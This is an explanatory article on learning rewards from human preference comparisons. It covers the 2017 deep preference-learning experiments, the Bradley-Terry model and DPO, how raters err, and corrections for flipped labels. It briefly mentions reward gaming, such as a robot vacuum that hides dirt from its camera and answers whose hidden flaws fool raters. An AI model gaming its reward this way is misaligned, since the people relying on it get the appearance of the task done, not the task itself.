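# Unsolved problems in learning rewards from human preferences: rater error, large state spaces and evaluation

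## How an agent learns a reward from human comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent on a task for which nobody has written a numerical score. A rater, who may be a person or another model, looks at two pieces of behaviour and says which is better. A program infers a reward from many such choices, and the agent trains on that reward. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games, but most people have encountered its results in chatbots, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The two names overlap in the literature. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses RLHF as the broader term, which also covers corrections, numerical scores and feedback in plain language.

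### Why learn a reward at all

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that must hold a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and after enough trial and error it may settle on a policy as simple as "on below 70, off otherwise". In CartPole, a harder textbook task, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The state is four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and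 the pole's angle and angular speed), the action is a push to the left or right, and each step earns a reward of 1 as long as the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart stays on its track.

Both of those rewards can be written in one line, but it is much less clear what to write for a robot that helps around the house. In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) trace the difficulty to four sources. First, an agent may collect the reward without doing the job. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera sees no dirt can cover the dirt up. Second, the reward usually has to both define the goal and guide the agent towards it, and these purposes conflict. Third, some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a simulated cancer-treatment task, call for an infinite penalty, which standard algorithms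 cannot handle, so the designer picks an arbitrary finite one. Fourth, when a task has several objectives, someone must set the trade-off between them, often without knowing what it should be.

An alternative is to show the agent what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning takes demonstrations of a task and infers a reward that would explain them. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this method needs good demonstrations and struggles to produce an agent better than its demonstrator, and that people often don't act the way they would want a machine to act. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) adds the case of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike ours, which a person could hardly steer through the desired motion. The paper's approach, which became the usual reference point for later work, requires only that people can recognise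 good behaviour.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues train two neural networks: a policy, and a reward model that assigns a number to each observation and action. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the reward that the reward model predicts. A program picks pairs of segments, which are short stretches of recorded observations and actions, and shows each pair to a rater as two film clips of one to two seconds. The rater selects the better clip, "tie" or "can't tell", and the program discards any pair marked "can't tell". Each remaining pair and its label form a comparison. Supervised learning refits the reward model to the comparisons, and the policy then trains on the refitted model, producing new behaviour from which the program picks more pairs. These processes run at the same time, so the agent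 doesn't have to wait for the rater.

The repetition matters because the policy keeps reaching situations that earlier comparisons did not cover. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their labels at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played the same volley over and over. In their normal set-up for the robot tasks, they collected a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy and the rest at a slowly falling rate as the agent improved.

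On the robot tasks, the team would have needed far more comparisons to reach the same result with single frames instead of clips. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. Raters needed a moment to understand what was going on, but beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The team chose the shortest clips for which this held. They asked raters which clip was better, rather than how good each one was from 1 to 10, because they found people much more consistent at comparing.

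### From a choice to a number

A label records a choice and no magnitude. To get numbers out of choices, one has to assume something about how raters choose. Write $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the reward that the model gives to the observation and action at step $t$, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the sums of these rewards over the two segments. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on the statistics of paired comparisons, sets the probability that the rater prefers segment 1 to

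$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

Chess players know a close relative of this formula from the Elo system, in which the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that these probabilities agree with the labels as well as possible. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all comparisons:

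$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1)\big].$$

Here $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$ if the rater chose segment 1, $\mu_1 = 0$ and $\mu_2 = 1$ if the rater chose segment 2, and both are $1/2$ for a tie.

Suppose the current reward model gives segment 1 a total reward of 3 and segment 2 a total of 1. The difference is 2, so the model predicts that the rater will prefer segment 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88. If the rater does, the comparison adds $-\ln 0.88$, about 0.13, to the loss. If the rater prefers segment 2, it adds $-\ln 0.12$, about 2.13. The derivative of the loss with respect to $R_1$ is $P(1 \succ 2) - \mu_1$, which is $-0.12$ for the expected label and $0.88$ for the surprising one. A label that contradicts the model's prediction therefore produces a gradient about seven times as large as one that agrees with it, whether the rater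 noticed something new or clicked on the wrong clip.

The formula depends only on the difference between the totals. Totals of 103 and 101 would give the same 0.88, so comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predictions to zero mean and a fixed spread before the policy trained on them. They also averaged the predictions of three reward models, each fitted to a different random resample of the data, and used the disagreement among the three to pick the next pairs. Finally, they built into the formula a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

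### What the 2017 experiments found

To measure whether the loop worked, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that already had a reward, hid that reward from the agent, and scored the result with it afterwards. A reward used this way is a reference reward. They also removed clues to the reward from the tasks. In the standard robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which reveals that falling is bad, so they replaced the early ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. In the games, they covered the part of the screen that displays the score.

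"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared three ways of training an agent on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. One agent trained on the reference reward. Another learned from a scripted rater, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher reference reward. The third learned from people, mostly contractors given a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They typically answered a query in three to five seconds and spent between 30 minutes and five hours on a task. Their instructions told them to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into that situation.

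On the robot tasks, training with 700 labels from the scripted rater worked nearly as well as training on the reference reward. With 1,400 labels it worked slightly better, which the team thought might be because the reward model also assigns reward to behaviour that usually comes just before success. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where 700 human labels clearly beat the scripted ones. The instructions had asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped. The reference reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less helpful.

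Atari games were harder. People answered 5,500 queries per game. Agents trained on scripted labels came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong with only 3,300 labels, and got there more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert. They never came close on SpaceInvaders and Breakout, although they improved a good deal. Human labels did about as well as the same number of scripted labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the weaker results from human labels may come from mistakes, disagreement between contractors working on the same run, or contractors labelling in bursts, which concentrates the comparisons in a narrow part of the game.

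Two games were exceptions to this pattern. In Qbert, where the player hops across a pyramid of blocks, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels did better than both the agent trained on scripted labels and an agent trained on the real score with the same kind of reinforcement learning algorithm. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it learns almost nothing from the score, but people tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

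These comparisons between people and scripts deserve some caution. Each human curve is a single run, while the scripted curves average five runs on robot tasks and three on games, so a moderate gap on one task could be luck. On two of the robot tasks, the rater was also one of the paper's authors. Still, the explanations for Ant and Enduro are plausible. On both tasks people departed from the reference reward, and the agent scored higher on that reward as a result. This matters for reading later experiments, because a scripted rater makes measurement clean but leaves out both the confusion that Qbert clips can cause and the help people gave in Enduro.

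The team also trained behaviours for which no reward existed. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 queries in under an hour, a two-legged one learned to run on one leg from 800, and a car in the game Enduro learned to stay level with the traffic from about 1,300. For these tasks the researchers did the labelling themselves, and the only way to judge success was to watch the videos.

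### The same step in language models

For a language model the state is a prompt and the action is a complete answer. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns from the Bradley-Terry loss to give each answer a single score, and reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert lists what differs from the robot case: an answer does not determine the next prompt, the reward arrives once for the whole answer, and the policy starts out as a capable model that training could easily damage. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model,

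$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and $\beta$ the strength of the leash. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

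Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, trains the policy on the comparisons themselves and drops the separate reward model. The derivation, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets it out, starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. For any reward $r$ the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

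where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$. Now $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone, with $y_w$ for the preferred answer, $y_l$ for the other one and $\sigma$ for the logistic function:

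$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

If $\beta = 0.1$ and a policy has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other, the bracket is about 0.14 and the implied preference probability is 0.53, so the loss still pushes the policy strongly in the same direction. DPO needs one fewer training stage and no reinforcement learning. It keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and uses the same labels, so wrong labels still affect training. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how such a policy behaves on unfamiliar inputs, compared with one trained on an explicit reward model.

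Human comparisons are now one of several training signals. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding, developers increasingly train on the result. Where no such check exists, *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies the two dominant kinds of supervision as preferences and rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for grading an answer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says most providers still depend heavily on RLHF but disclose little about it. The rater, however, is often a model. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels are consistent but systematically biased. He adds that leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Because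 so little is published, his account rests more on an insider's knowledge than on measurement.

These prices also make one conclusion from 2017 out of date. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 in minimum-wage labour, or less than a cent each, compared with $25 for computing. They inferred that efforts to save on labels were already reaching diminishing returns. At Lambert's prices, the same 5,000 labels would cost at least $5,000.

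### Questions already open in 2017

Wirth and colleagues published their survey in December 2017, after the Atari results had appeared, and were less optimistic about scaling up. Most algorithms had succeeded on toy problems that needed between 5 and 40 preferences. A chess program that learned to evaluate positions from annotated games needed 2.12 million preferences for its best results, even though it used only 15 features, all picked by hand. Methods that could learn more complicated rewards from little data required too much computation as the number of features grew. The deep networks of Christiano and colleagues could handle the features but needed many more labels. Wirth and colleagues call the complexity of the learning problem the field's most substantial difficulty. They also found no satisfactory account of how an agent should explore its environment and its rater's preferences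 at the same time.

The survey also listed rater error, though less prominently. It defines a preference as a random draw from a usually unknown distribution, because the rater can make mistakes. Methods commonly simplified the problem by ignoring this randomness or by assuming that a rater can always rank two behaviours. But a rater who cares about both speed and safety may be unable to rank two clips when one is faster and the other safer. Wirth and colleagues also called for methods that could compare behaviours starting from different situations, rule out rare disasters, and combine comparisons with demonstrations and scores. Christiano and colleagues' raters were already comparing behaviours with different starting situations, under instructions to disregard the difference.

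Wirth and colleagues concluded in their survey that the existing algorithms could not be compared satisfactorily. Research groups had altered familiar reinforcement learning problems in different ways, by adding noise or removing the conditions that end an episode. Even when two papers used the same task, their results were usually not comparable. Work on real hardware could be even harder to assess. In one study, a robot arm learned from people's preferences to hand a bottle to someone sitting, walking or running. Its performance, averaged over five trials, rose steadily and levelled off after about 80 policy updates, but Wirth and colleagues could not determine how many preferences it had used or how far its final policy was from the best possible one.

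## How raters err and what the preference model assumes about them

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that raters sometimes pick the worse segment. If one segment's reward is higher by 2, the formula gives the other a 12% chance of winning the comparison, and if it is higher by 6, about 0.25%. Errors that follow this pattern are harmless and even informative, since a pair on which raters split 60 to 40 must be closer in reward than one on which they split 95 to 5. Errors that follow some other pattern cause problems, and raters might make them for at least four reasons.

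### Four sources of wrong labels

A rater can know which clip is better and still click on the other one. These slips happen on easy and hard pairs alike, so their rate does not fall towards zero as the gap in reward grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore included in their formula a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

A rater can also have all the evidence on the screen and fail to take it in. A fluent answer may contain a factual error that takes ten minutes to find, while its length, format and confident tone are obvious at a glance. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes this with one equation. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in reward that the rater would find after full deliberation. The log odds of choosing item 1, that is $\ln \frac{P}{1-P}$, are then

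$$\ell = d + a\,\Delta,$$

where $a \ge 0$ measures how much attention the rater gives to that pair, and $d$ is a default, such as a pull towards whichever item comes first or looks familiar. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which $a = 1$ and $d = 0$ for every pair. The equation borrows from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of gathering information. The costlier the information, the smaller $a$ becomes. Xing offers the theory as motivation and does not claim to derive raters' behaviour from it. Under this model an even split of labels can mean that two items are nearly equal, or that they differ a great deal and raters don't notice. A Bradley-Terry fit treats both cases as near-equality.

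Giving raters more time reduces errors from inattention, but not errors caused by clips that leave out the relevant fact. The standard simulated robot tasks penalise large motor torques, which nobody can see in a video. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty from their reference reward because it poorly reflected what people would prefer from watching the clips. Outside an experiment, nobody can remove the parts of a goal that raters can't see. The robot vacuum cleaner that covers up dirt would satisfy a rater whose clip shows only a clean floor.

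Finally, a rater who sees everything, pays attention and presses the intended button may still judge by a rule other than the sum of rewards in the formula.

### Judging decisions instead of summed reward

Suppose a robot must reach a goal ten steps away and loses one point per step. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps in the opposite direction. Both segments have a total reward of −2, so the usual formula predicts that raters are equally likely to choose either one, although most people would surely choose the segment in which the robot gets closer.

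Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that raters respond to regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available ones:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the total reward the best policy would collect from state $s_t$ onwards, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the total if the agent takes action $a_t$ first and follows the best policy after that. When each action has only one possible outcome, the intermediate terms cancel and regret equals $V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(R + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$, where $R$ is the reward summed over the segment. In the example, the starting value is −10. Two steps towards the goal leave a value of −8, so the regret is $-10-(-2-8) = 0$. Two steps away leave a value of −12, so the regret is 4. The regret-based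 model applies the same logistic function to the difference in regret and predicts that raters will choose the first segment 98% of the time.

Regret and summed reward can also rank segments differently when the segments start from different situations. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but not yet hitting it, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward, so the first clip ranks higher by summed reward, but the second ranks higher by regret. Christiano and colleagues told raters to disregard how the agent got into its situation, which arguably encouraged them to judge by regret, while the formula assumed they judged by summed reward.

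Knox and colleagues collected human comparisons in a grid world and found that the regret-based model predicted them better than summed reward did. Policies learned with it also tended to match people's preferences better. But the model assumes that raters can recognise the best course of action, which becomes less plausible as tasks exceed their expertise. It is also harder to use, because the learner must re-estimate $V^*$ whenever the reward model changes, and most work still uses summed reward.

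*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that when raters judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward, the learner recovers the optimal advantage. This is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. An agent that maximised the exact advantage would still behave optimally, since only the best actions avoid a loss. However, the learned values would describe which actions serve the goal in one particular environment rather than the goal itself.

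The rule that raters apply depends partly on how researchers ask for their preferences. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to move raters towards a chosen rule without changing what they wanted. Showing raters the computed regret or summed reward of each segment brought their answers close to the corresponding rule, and so did training them to apply it. Showing the computed values is only a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the reward in advance. When trained raters had to apply what they had learned to a new task, they no longer conformed to one of the rules, possibly because the procedure tired them. Rewording the question helped only for some rules in some settings.

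The paper adds a rule that matters when outcomes depend partly on luck. A rater who judges by regret disapproves of buying a lottery ticket even if it wins, whereas one who judges by the change in expected return gives credit for the win. These distinctions largely disappear for a chatbot that produces a single answer, but they would matter again if raters compared long conversations or sequences of actions.

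### What random flips do to the fitted reward

Slips are the easiest error to analyse. Suppose that a rater without slips would choose segment 1 with probability $P$, and that each label then flips with probability $e$, whatever the segments contain. The recorded label favours segment 1 if the rater meant it and no flip occurred, or if the rater meant segment 2 and a flip did occur:

$$P_{\text{obs}} = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = (1-2e)P + e.$$

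If the true reward gap between two segments is 2, the probability of preferring the better one is $P = 0.88$. If labels flip with probability 0.2, the observed probability falls to $0.6 \times 0.88 + 0.2$, or about 0.73. A Bradley-Terry fit that doesn't model the flips then estimates a gap of $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 0.99. This is about half the true gap, but the better segment still ranks higher, as it would with any flip probability below one half.

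Uniform flips shrink large reward gaps more than small ones. If 20% of choices are flipped, the observed probability of preferring one segment to another cannot exceed 0.8, so a gap fitted to that pair alone cannot exceed $\ln 4$, about 1.39. Among three items with true gaps of 2, 2 and 4, the pairwise fits would be 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32. The two smaller gaps no longer sum to the largest, so a single reward function can only approximate all three. The ranking is still correct if every pair is compared equally often, because a Bradley-Terry fit then ranks items by their share of wins, and uniform flips pull every share towards one half by the same factor.

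With enough labels, a learner can still recover the order despite these flips. For close pairs, a flip probability of $e$ multiplies the information in each label by $(1-2e)^2$, so the learner needs about 2.8 times as many labels when $e$ is 0.2 and 25 times as many when it is 0.4.

A known flip probability can also go into the formula. Christiano and colleagues make this correction by assuming that 10% of answers are random. Half of those are right by luck, so $0.9P + 0.05$ is the expression above with $e = 0.05$. The correction shrinks the gradient from labels that contradict the reward model's predictions. The gradient drops from 0.88 to 0.60 when the predicted gap is 2, and from nearly 1 to 0.04 when it is 6, because a slip is then a much more likely explanation than a considered judgement. This protects the reward model from stray clicks, but it also makes the model's confident mistakes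 harder for raters to correct.

### Errors that depend on the content

A uniform flip rate makes errors equally likely on every pair, but inattention, missing information and a different rule for judging cause more errors on some pairs than on others. Suppose raters miss a hidden error in long, confident answers, which flips 70% of the labels on pairs where the worse answer is longer. If the true reward gap is 2, the observed probability of a label favoring the better answer is $-0.4 \times 0.88 + 0.7$, about 0.35. The fitted gap is then −0.63, so the reward model scores the worse answer higher. More labels of the same kind make this estimate more precise but do not correct it.

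This problem would be hard to detect from the overall flip rate. If such pairs made up a tenth of the data and raters made no errors elsewhere, flips would affect only 7% of labels, far fewer than the 20% that left the order intact above. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore models flips in language-model data as depending on features such as answer length.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even if the majority of raters is right about every pair. Xing constructs a case with three items, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. A's advantages are hard for raters to notice, but the difference between B and C is easy to see. Suppose the log odds of raters choosing the better item are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins about 120 times, 60 against B and 60 against C. B wins about 128 times, 40 against A and 88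 against C. A Bradley-Terry fit therefore ranks B above A, although A has the higher true reward.

Low attention increases the number of labels needed even when it doesn't reverse any preferences. Xing derives a lower bound on the number of labels that any method needs to tell which of two items is better with at most a 5% chance of error. For a true gap of 1 and full attention ($a = 1$), the bound is 4 labels. At a tenth of that attention, it is about 325. The usefulness of labels depends on the information that raters attend to, so a thousand hasty labels can be less useful than a few dozen careful ones.

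### Scripted raters with built-in flaws

Experimenters who want to know how a learning method copes with errors usually program them. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, replaced the infallible scripted rater of earlier tests with a family of flawed ones, which became a common way to test robustness. Their basic formula is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big[-k\,(G_1 - G_2)\big]}, \qquad G_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^i_t, a^i_t),$$

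where $r$ is the reference reward and $H$ the length of the segment. The rationality coefficient $k$ sets how reliably the rater picks the better segment: at $k = 0$ the choice is a coin toss, and as $k$ grows without limit the rater becomes infallible. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes the rater forgetful when it is below 1. Each test changes one thing at a time.

| Scripted rater | How it answers | Setting |
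|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the segment with the higher total | $k \to \infty$, $\gamma = 1$ |
| Stochastic | Picks at random according to the formula | $k = 1$ |
| Myopic | Picks the higher total, but gives more weight to the end of the clip | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if neither segment reaches a threshold | Threshold at 10% of the agent's current average return, scaled to clip length |
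| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold | Same threshold |
| Mistaken | Answers like the oracle, then flips the label | 10% of answers |

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight. The stochastic rater is harder to interpret because $k$ appears only multiplied by the reward. Doubling $k$ has the same effect as doubling every reward, so $k = 1$ produces few errors on a task with large rewards and many on a task with small ones. For the same reason, a learner cannot estimate both $k$ and the scale of the reward from labels.

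Lee and colleagues ran two learning methods on two simulated walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per setting. PrefPPO updates the 2017 method with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. PEBBLE first lets the agent explore without any reward, so that the first pairs show varied behaviour, and relabels all past experience whenever the reward model changes. They scored the walking tasks by dividing the agent's return by that of an agent trained on the reference reward, and the arm tasks by success rate.

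PEBBLE did better on most tasks. Both methods learned fairly efficiently from correct labels, but often performed poorly with the mistaken and stochastic raters. On Quadruped, the harder walking task, raters that could declare a tie or skip a pair were more useful than the oracle, which had to choose a winner however small the difference. Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which changes the training targets from 1 and 0 to 0.95 and 0.05. It made hardly any difference on the other walking robot with 500 comparisons from the mistaken rater.

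This result does not contradict the algebra, in which a 10% flip rate leaves the ranking unchanged and increases the data needed by little more than half, because the algebra describes a perfect fit to unlimited labels. The walking robots had between 500 and 2,000 labels, and a neural network can overfit to individual wrong ones. The agent also trains on the reward model while it is still inaccurate, and the agent's behaviour then determines which pairs come next. *B-Pref* does not isolate these causes.

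All six raters judge only by the reference reward. None overlooks hidden flaws, favors long answers or judges by regret, and only the myopic rater's errors depend on what happens in the clip. A method that performs well with the mistaken rater has shown that it can cope with random slips.

### How far real raters depart from a reference reward

Human labels on some robot tasks look much worse than anything in *B-Pref*. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked previously published human comparisons for an Adroit task in which a simulated robot hand turns a pen. The flip rate, or how often the label contradicted the reference reward, was 60% on the pen-human data set and 55% on pen-cloned, whereas random labels would give about 50%.

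Yang and colleagues call this noise and conclude that label quality is the main limit on their method's performance on Adroit. As support, they flipped labels at random on Quadruped tasks and found that preference-based methods performed worse as the flip rate approached 50%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because uniform flips at a rate of 60% would make $1-2e$ negative and reverse the fitted reward. Yet policies trained on the human labels reached returns of 70.2 on pen-human and 89.0 on pen-cloned with Yang and colleagues' method, and 76.3 and 75.1 with a competing one. A third method reached only 4.5 and 14.4.

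Those returns don't show that the labels were right either. Agents that learn from fixed recordings can do well on data sets in this family even with a wrong reward, a problem that led Yang and colleagues to run their main tests on other tasks. It is therefore unclear what the 60% consists of. The raters may have been careless. They may also have compared clips with almost the same return, where the reference reward's ranking means little, or responded to something visible that the reward leaves out.

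A flip rate measured this way is a rate of disagreement with the reference reward, and it is a rate of error only if that reward is right. In the example of the robot and the goal, a small bonus for stepping the wrong way would make every rater who judges by regret count as mistaken. Departing from the reference reward can even help the agent, as it did on Ant and Enduro. Raters may also override their own judgement on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people sometimes did this once they believed their answers would train a system, because they wanted to teach it certain norms.

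Chatbots usually have no reference reward to count flips against, but researchers can look for contradictions among the votes. If a single score for each model generated the votes through the Bradley-Terry formula, the log odds of A over B and of B over C would add up to those of A over C. Xing tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Ties made up 31% of the 57,477 votes. After he removed them and the pairs of models that were rarely compared, 15,001 votes on 32 models remained. About 4.2% of the variation in log odds could not come from any set of scores. In simulations of votes drawn from the best-fitting scores, chance alone produced 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% one time in twenty.

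The misfit is real but small, and it weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. Inattention is also not the only possible explanation. Pooling votes from many people and many kinds of prompt can produce the same pattern. Slips made at a uniform rate would also produce it to a slight degree, because they compress large gaps more than small ones.

### Separating goals from mistakes

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot show whether disagreement comes from the rater's goals or from the rater's errors. A person's choices depend on what they want and how they act on it, and an observer sees only the choices. The same choices fit someone who wants a thing and pursues it well, someone who wants the opposite and pursues it as badly as possible, and someone who wants nothing and acts from habit. Watching for longer doesn't help, since all these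 accounts predict the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because reversing both the goal and the competence adds little complexity to an account.

Xing proves a version of this for comparisons. Suppose the log odds of raters choosing A over B are 1. A reward gap of 1 with full attention would produce these odds, as would a gap of 5 with an attention of 0.2. A gap of −1, meaning B is better, would also produce them if raters have a default of 2 in favour of A. For any rewards and levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed probabilities exactly. Using a larger reward model or collecting more labels of the same kind cannot determine which explanation is correct.

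In practice, nobody starts from such ignorance, and few would seriously suppose that raters reliably choose what they dislike. Once a researcher rules out defaults and assumes equal attention to all pairs, Xing's equation determines the reward up to its scale and zero point. Experimental design can also remove some defaults. If raters see each pair in both orders, a pull towards the first item raises the log odds in one order and lowers them by the same amount in the other, so averaging the two removes it. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons generated by regret identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one. These results are compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's claim, which is only that the assumptions can't come from the behaviour itself. The practical dispute is about how weak the assumptions can be, and equal attention is a strong assumption when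 the most important flaws are the hardest to notice.

Response times may also help. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gap in closeness was known. The same gap affected some participants' choices six times as strongly as others', which shows directly that $a$ varied between people, whether because of attention, effort or eyesight. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the gap, but response time gave some. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Annotation platforms typically already record response times.

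It is uncertain how far this applies to judging chatbots or robots. In the bar task, raters can see everything relevant, so a slow decision usually means the options were close. But a rater who misses the error in a chatbot's fluent answer may decide as quickly as one who has good reason to be sure.

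## Finding and correcting wrong labels

Most methods for dealing with wrong labels use only the segments, the labels, and a reward model fitted to those same labels, not response times. One method corrects for the average flip rate without identifying which labels are wrong. Most of the others use the reward model's predictions to identify them, which works fairly well when the errors are random but can fail badly when they aren't.

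### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Suppose every label flips with the same known probability $e$, whatever the segments contain. Let $L_{\text{given}}$ be the ordinary loss on the recorded label and $L_{\text{opp}}$ the loss on the opposite label. The corrected loss is

$$L_{\text{corr}} = \frac{(1-e)\,L_{\text{given}} - e\,L_{\text{opp}}}{1-2e}.$$

To check the formula, take a rater who really prefers segment 1, and write $L_1$ and $L_2$ for the ordinary losses on the two possible labels. The record shows the right label with probability $1-e$ and the wrong one with probability $e$, so the average corrected loss is

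$$(1-e)\,\frac{(1-e)L_1 - eL_2}{1-2e} + e\,\frac{(1-e)L_2 - eL_1}{1-2e} = \frac{(1-e)^2-e^2}{1-2e}\,L_1 = L_1.$$

The terms in $L_2$ cancel, leaving the loss that a correct label would have given. At $e = 0.2$, the given label gets a weight of 1.33 and its opposite a weight of −0.33, which amounts to using these values as training targets in place of 1 and 0. Label smoothing, which helped little with the walking robot in *B-Pref*, instead moves the targets closer together.

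Robust DPO, a version of DPO for randomly flipped labels, applies these weights to the DPO loss. In the earlier DPO example, the policy gave the better answer a 53% chance of winning, and a correct label pushed the policy towards that answer with a strength of 0.47. With the correction, a correct label pushes with a strength of 0.80, and a flipped label pushes towards the worse answer with a strength of 0.87. If a fifth of labels are flipped, the average push towards the better answer is $0.8 \times 0.80 - 0.2 \times 0.87 = 0.47$, the same as from a correct label without the correction.

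The corrected loss is right on average, but the contributions of individual labels are larger and partly cancel, so the estimate is noisier. A flipped label changes the corrected loss by the predicted reward gap divided by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the flip rate. Flips therefore add variance equal to $e(1-e)/(1-2e)^2$ times the square of the gap. This factor is 0.44 at a flip rate of 0.2, 6 at 0.4 and about 25 at 0.45. At 0.5 the labels are random, and no weighting can recover anything from them.

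The corrected loss can also fail on small data sets. It has no minimum on a single comparison, because the term with the negative weight keeps falling as the reward model becomes more confident in the recorded choice. A network that can memorise individual comparisons can therefore lower its loss indefinitely by exaggerating reward gaps. Christiano and colleagues avoid this by putting the flip probability inside the preference formula, which keeps the loss from falling below a fixed value.

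Both corrections need a value for $e$, and a wrong guess distorts the result. Suppose the true gap is 2 and the flip rate is 0.2, so that 73% of labels favour the better segment. With unlimited labels, assuming a flip rate of 0.1 gives an estimated gap of 1.30, while assuming 0.25 gives 3.10. Above 0.27, no finite gap fits the data. The better segment still ranks higher in every case, so guessing too low is safer than guessing too high.

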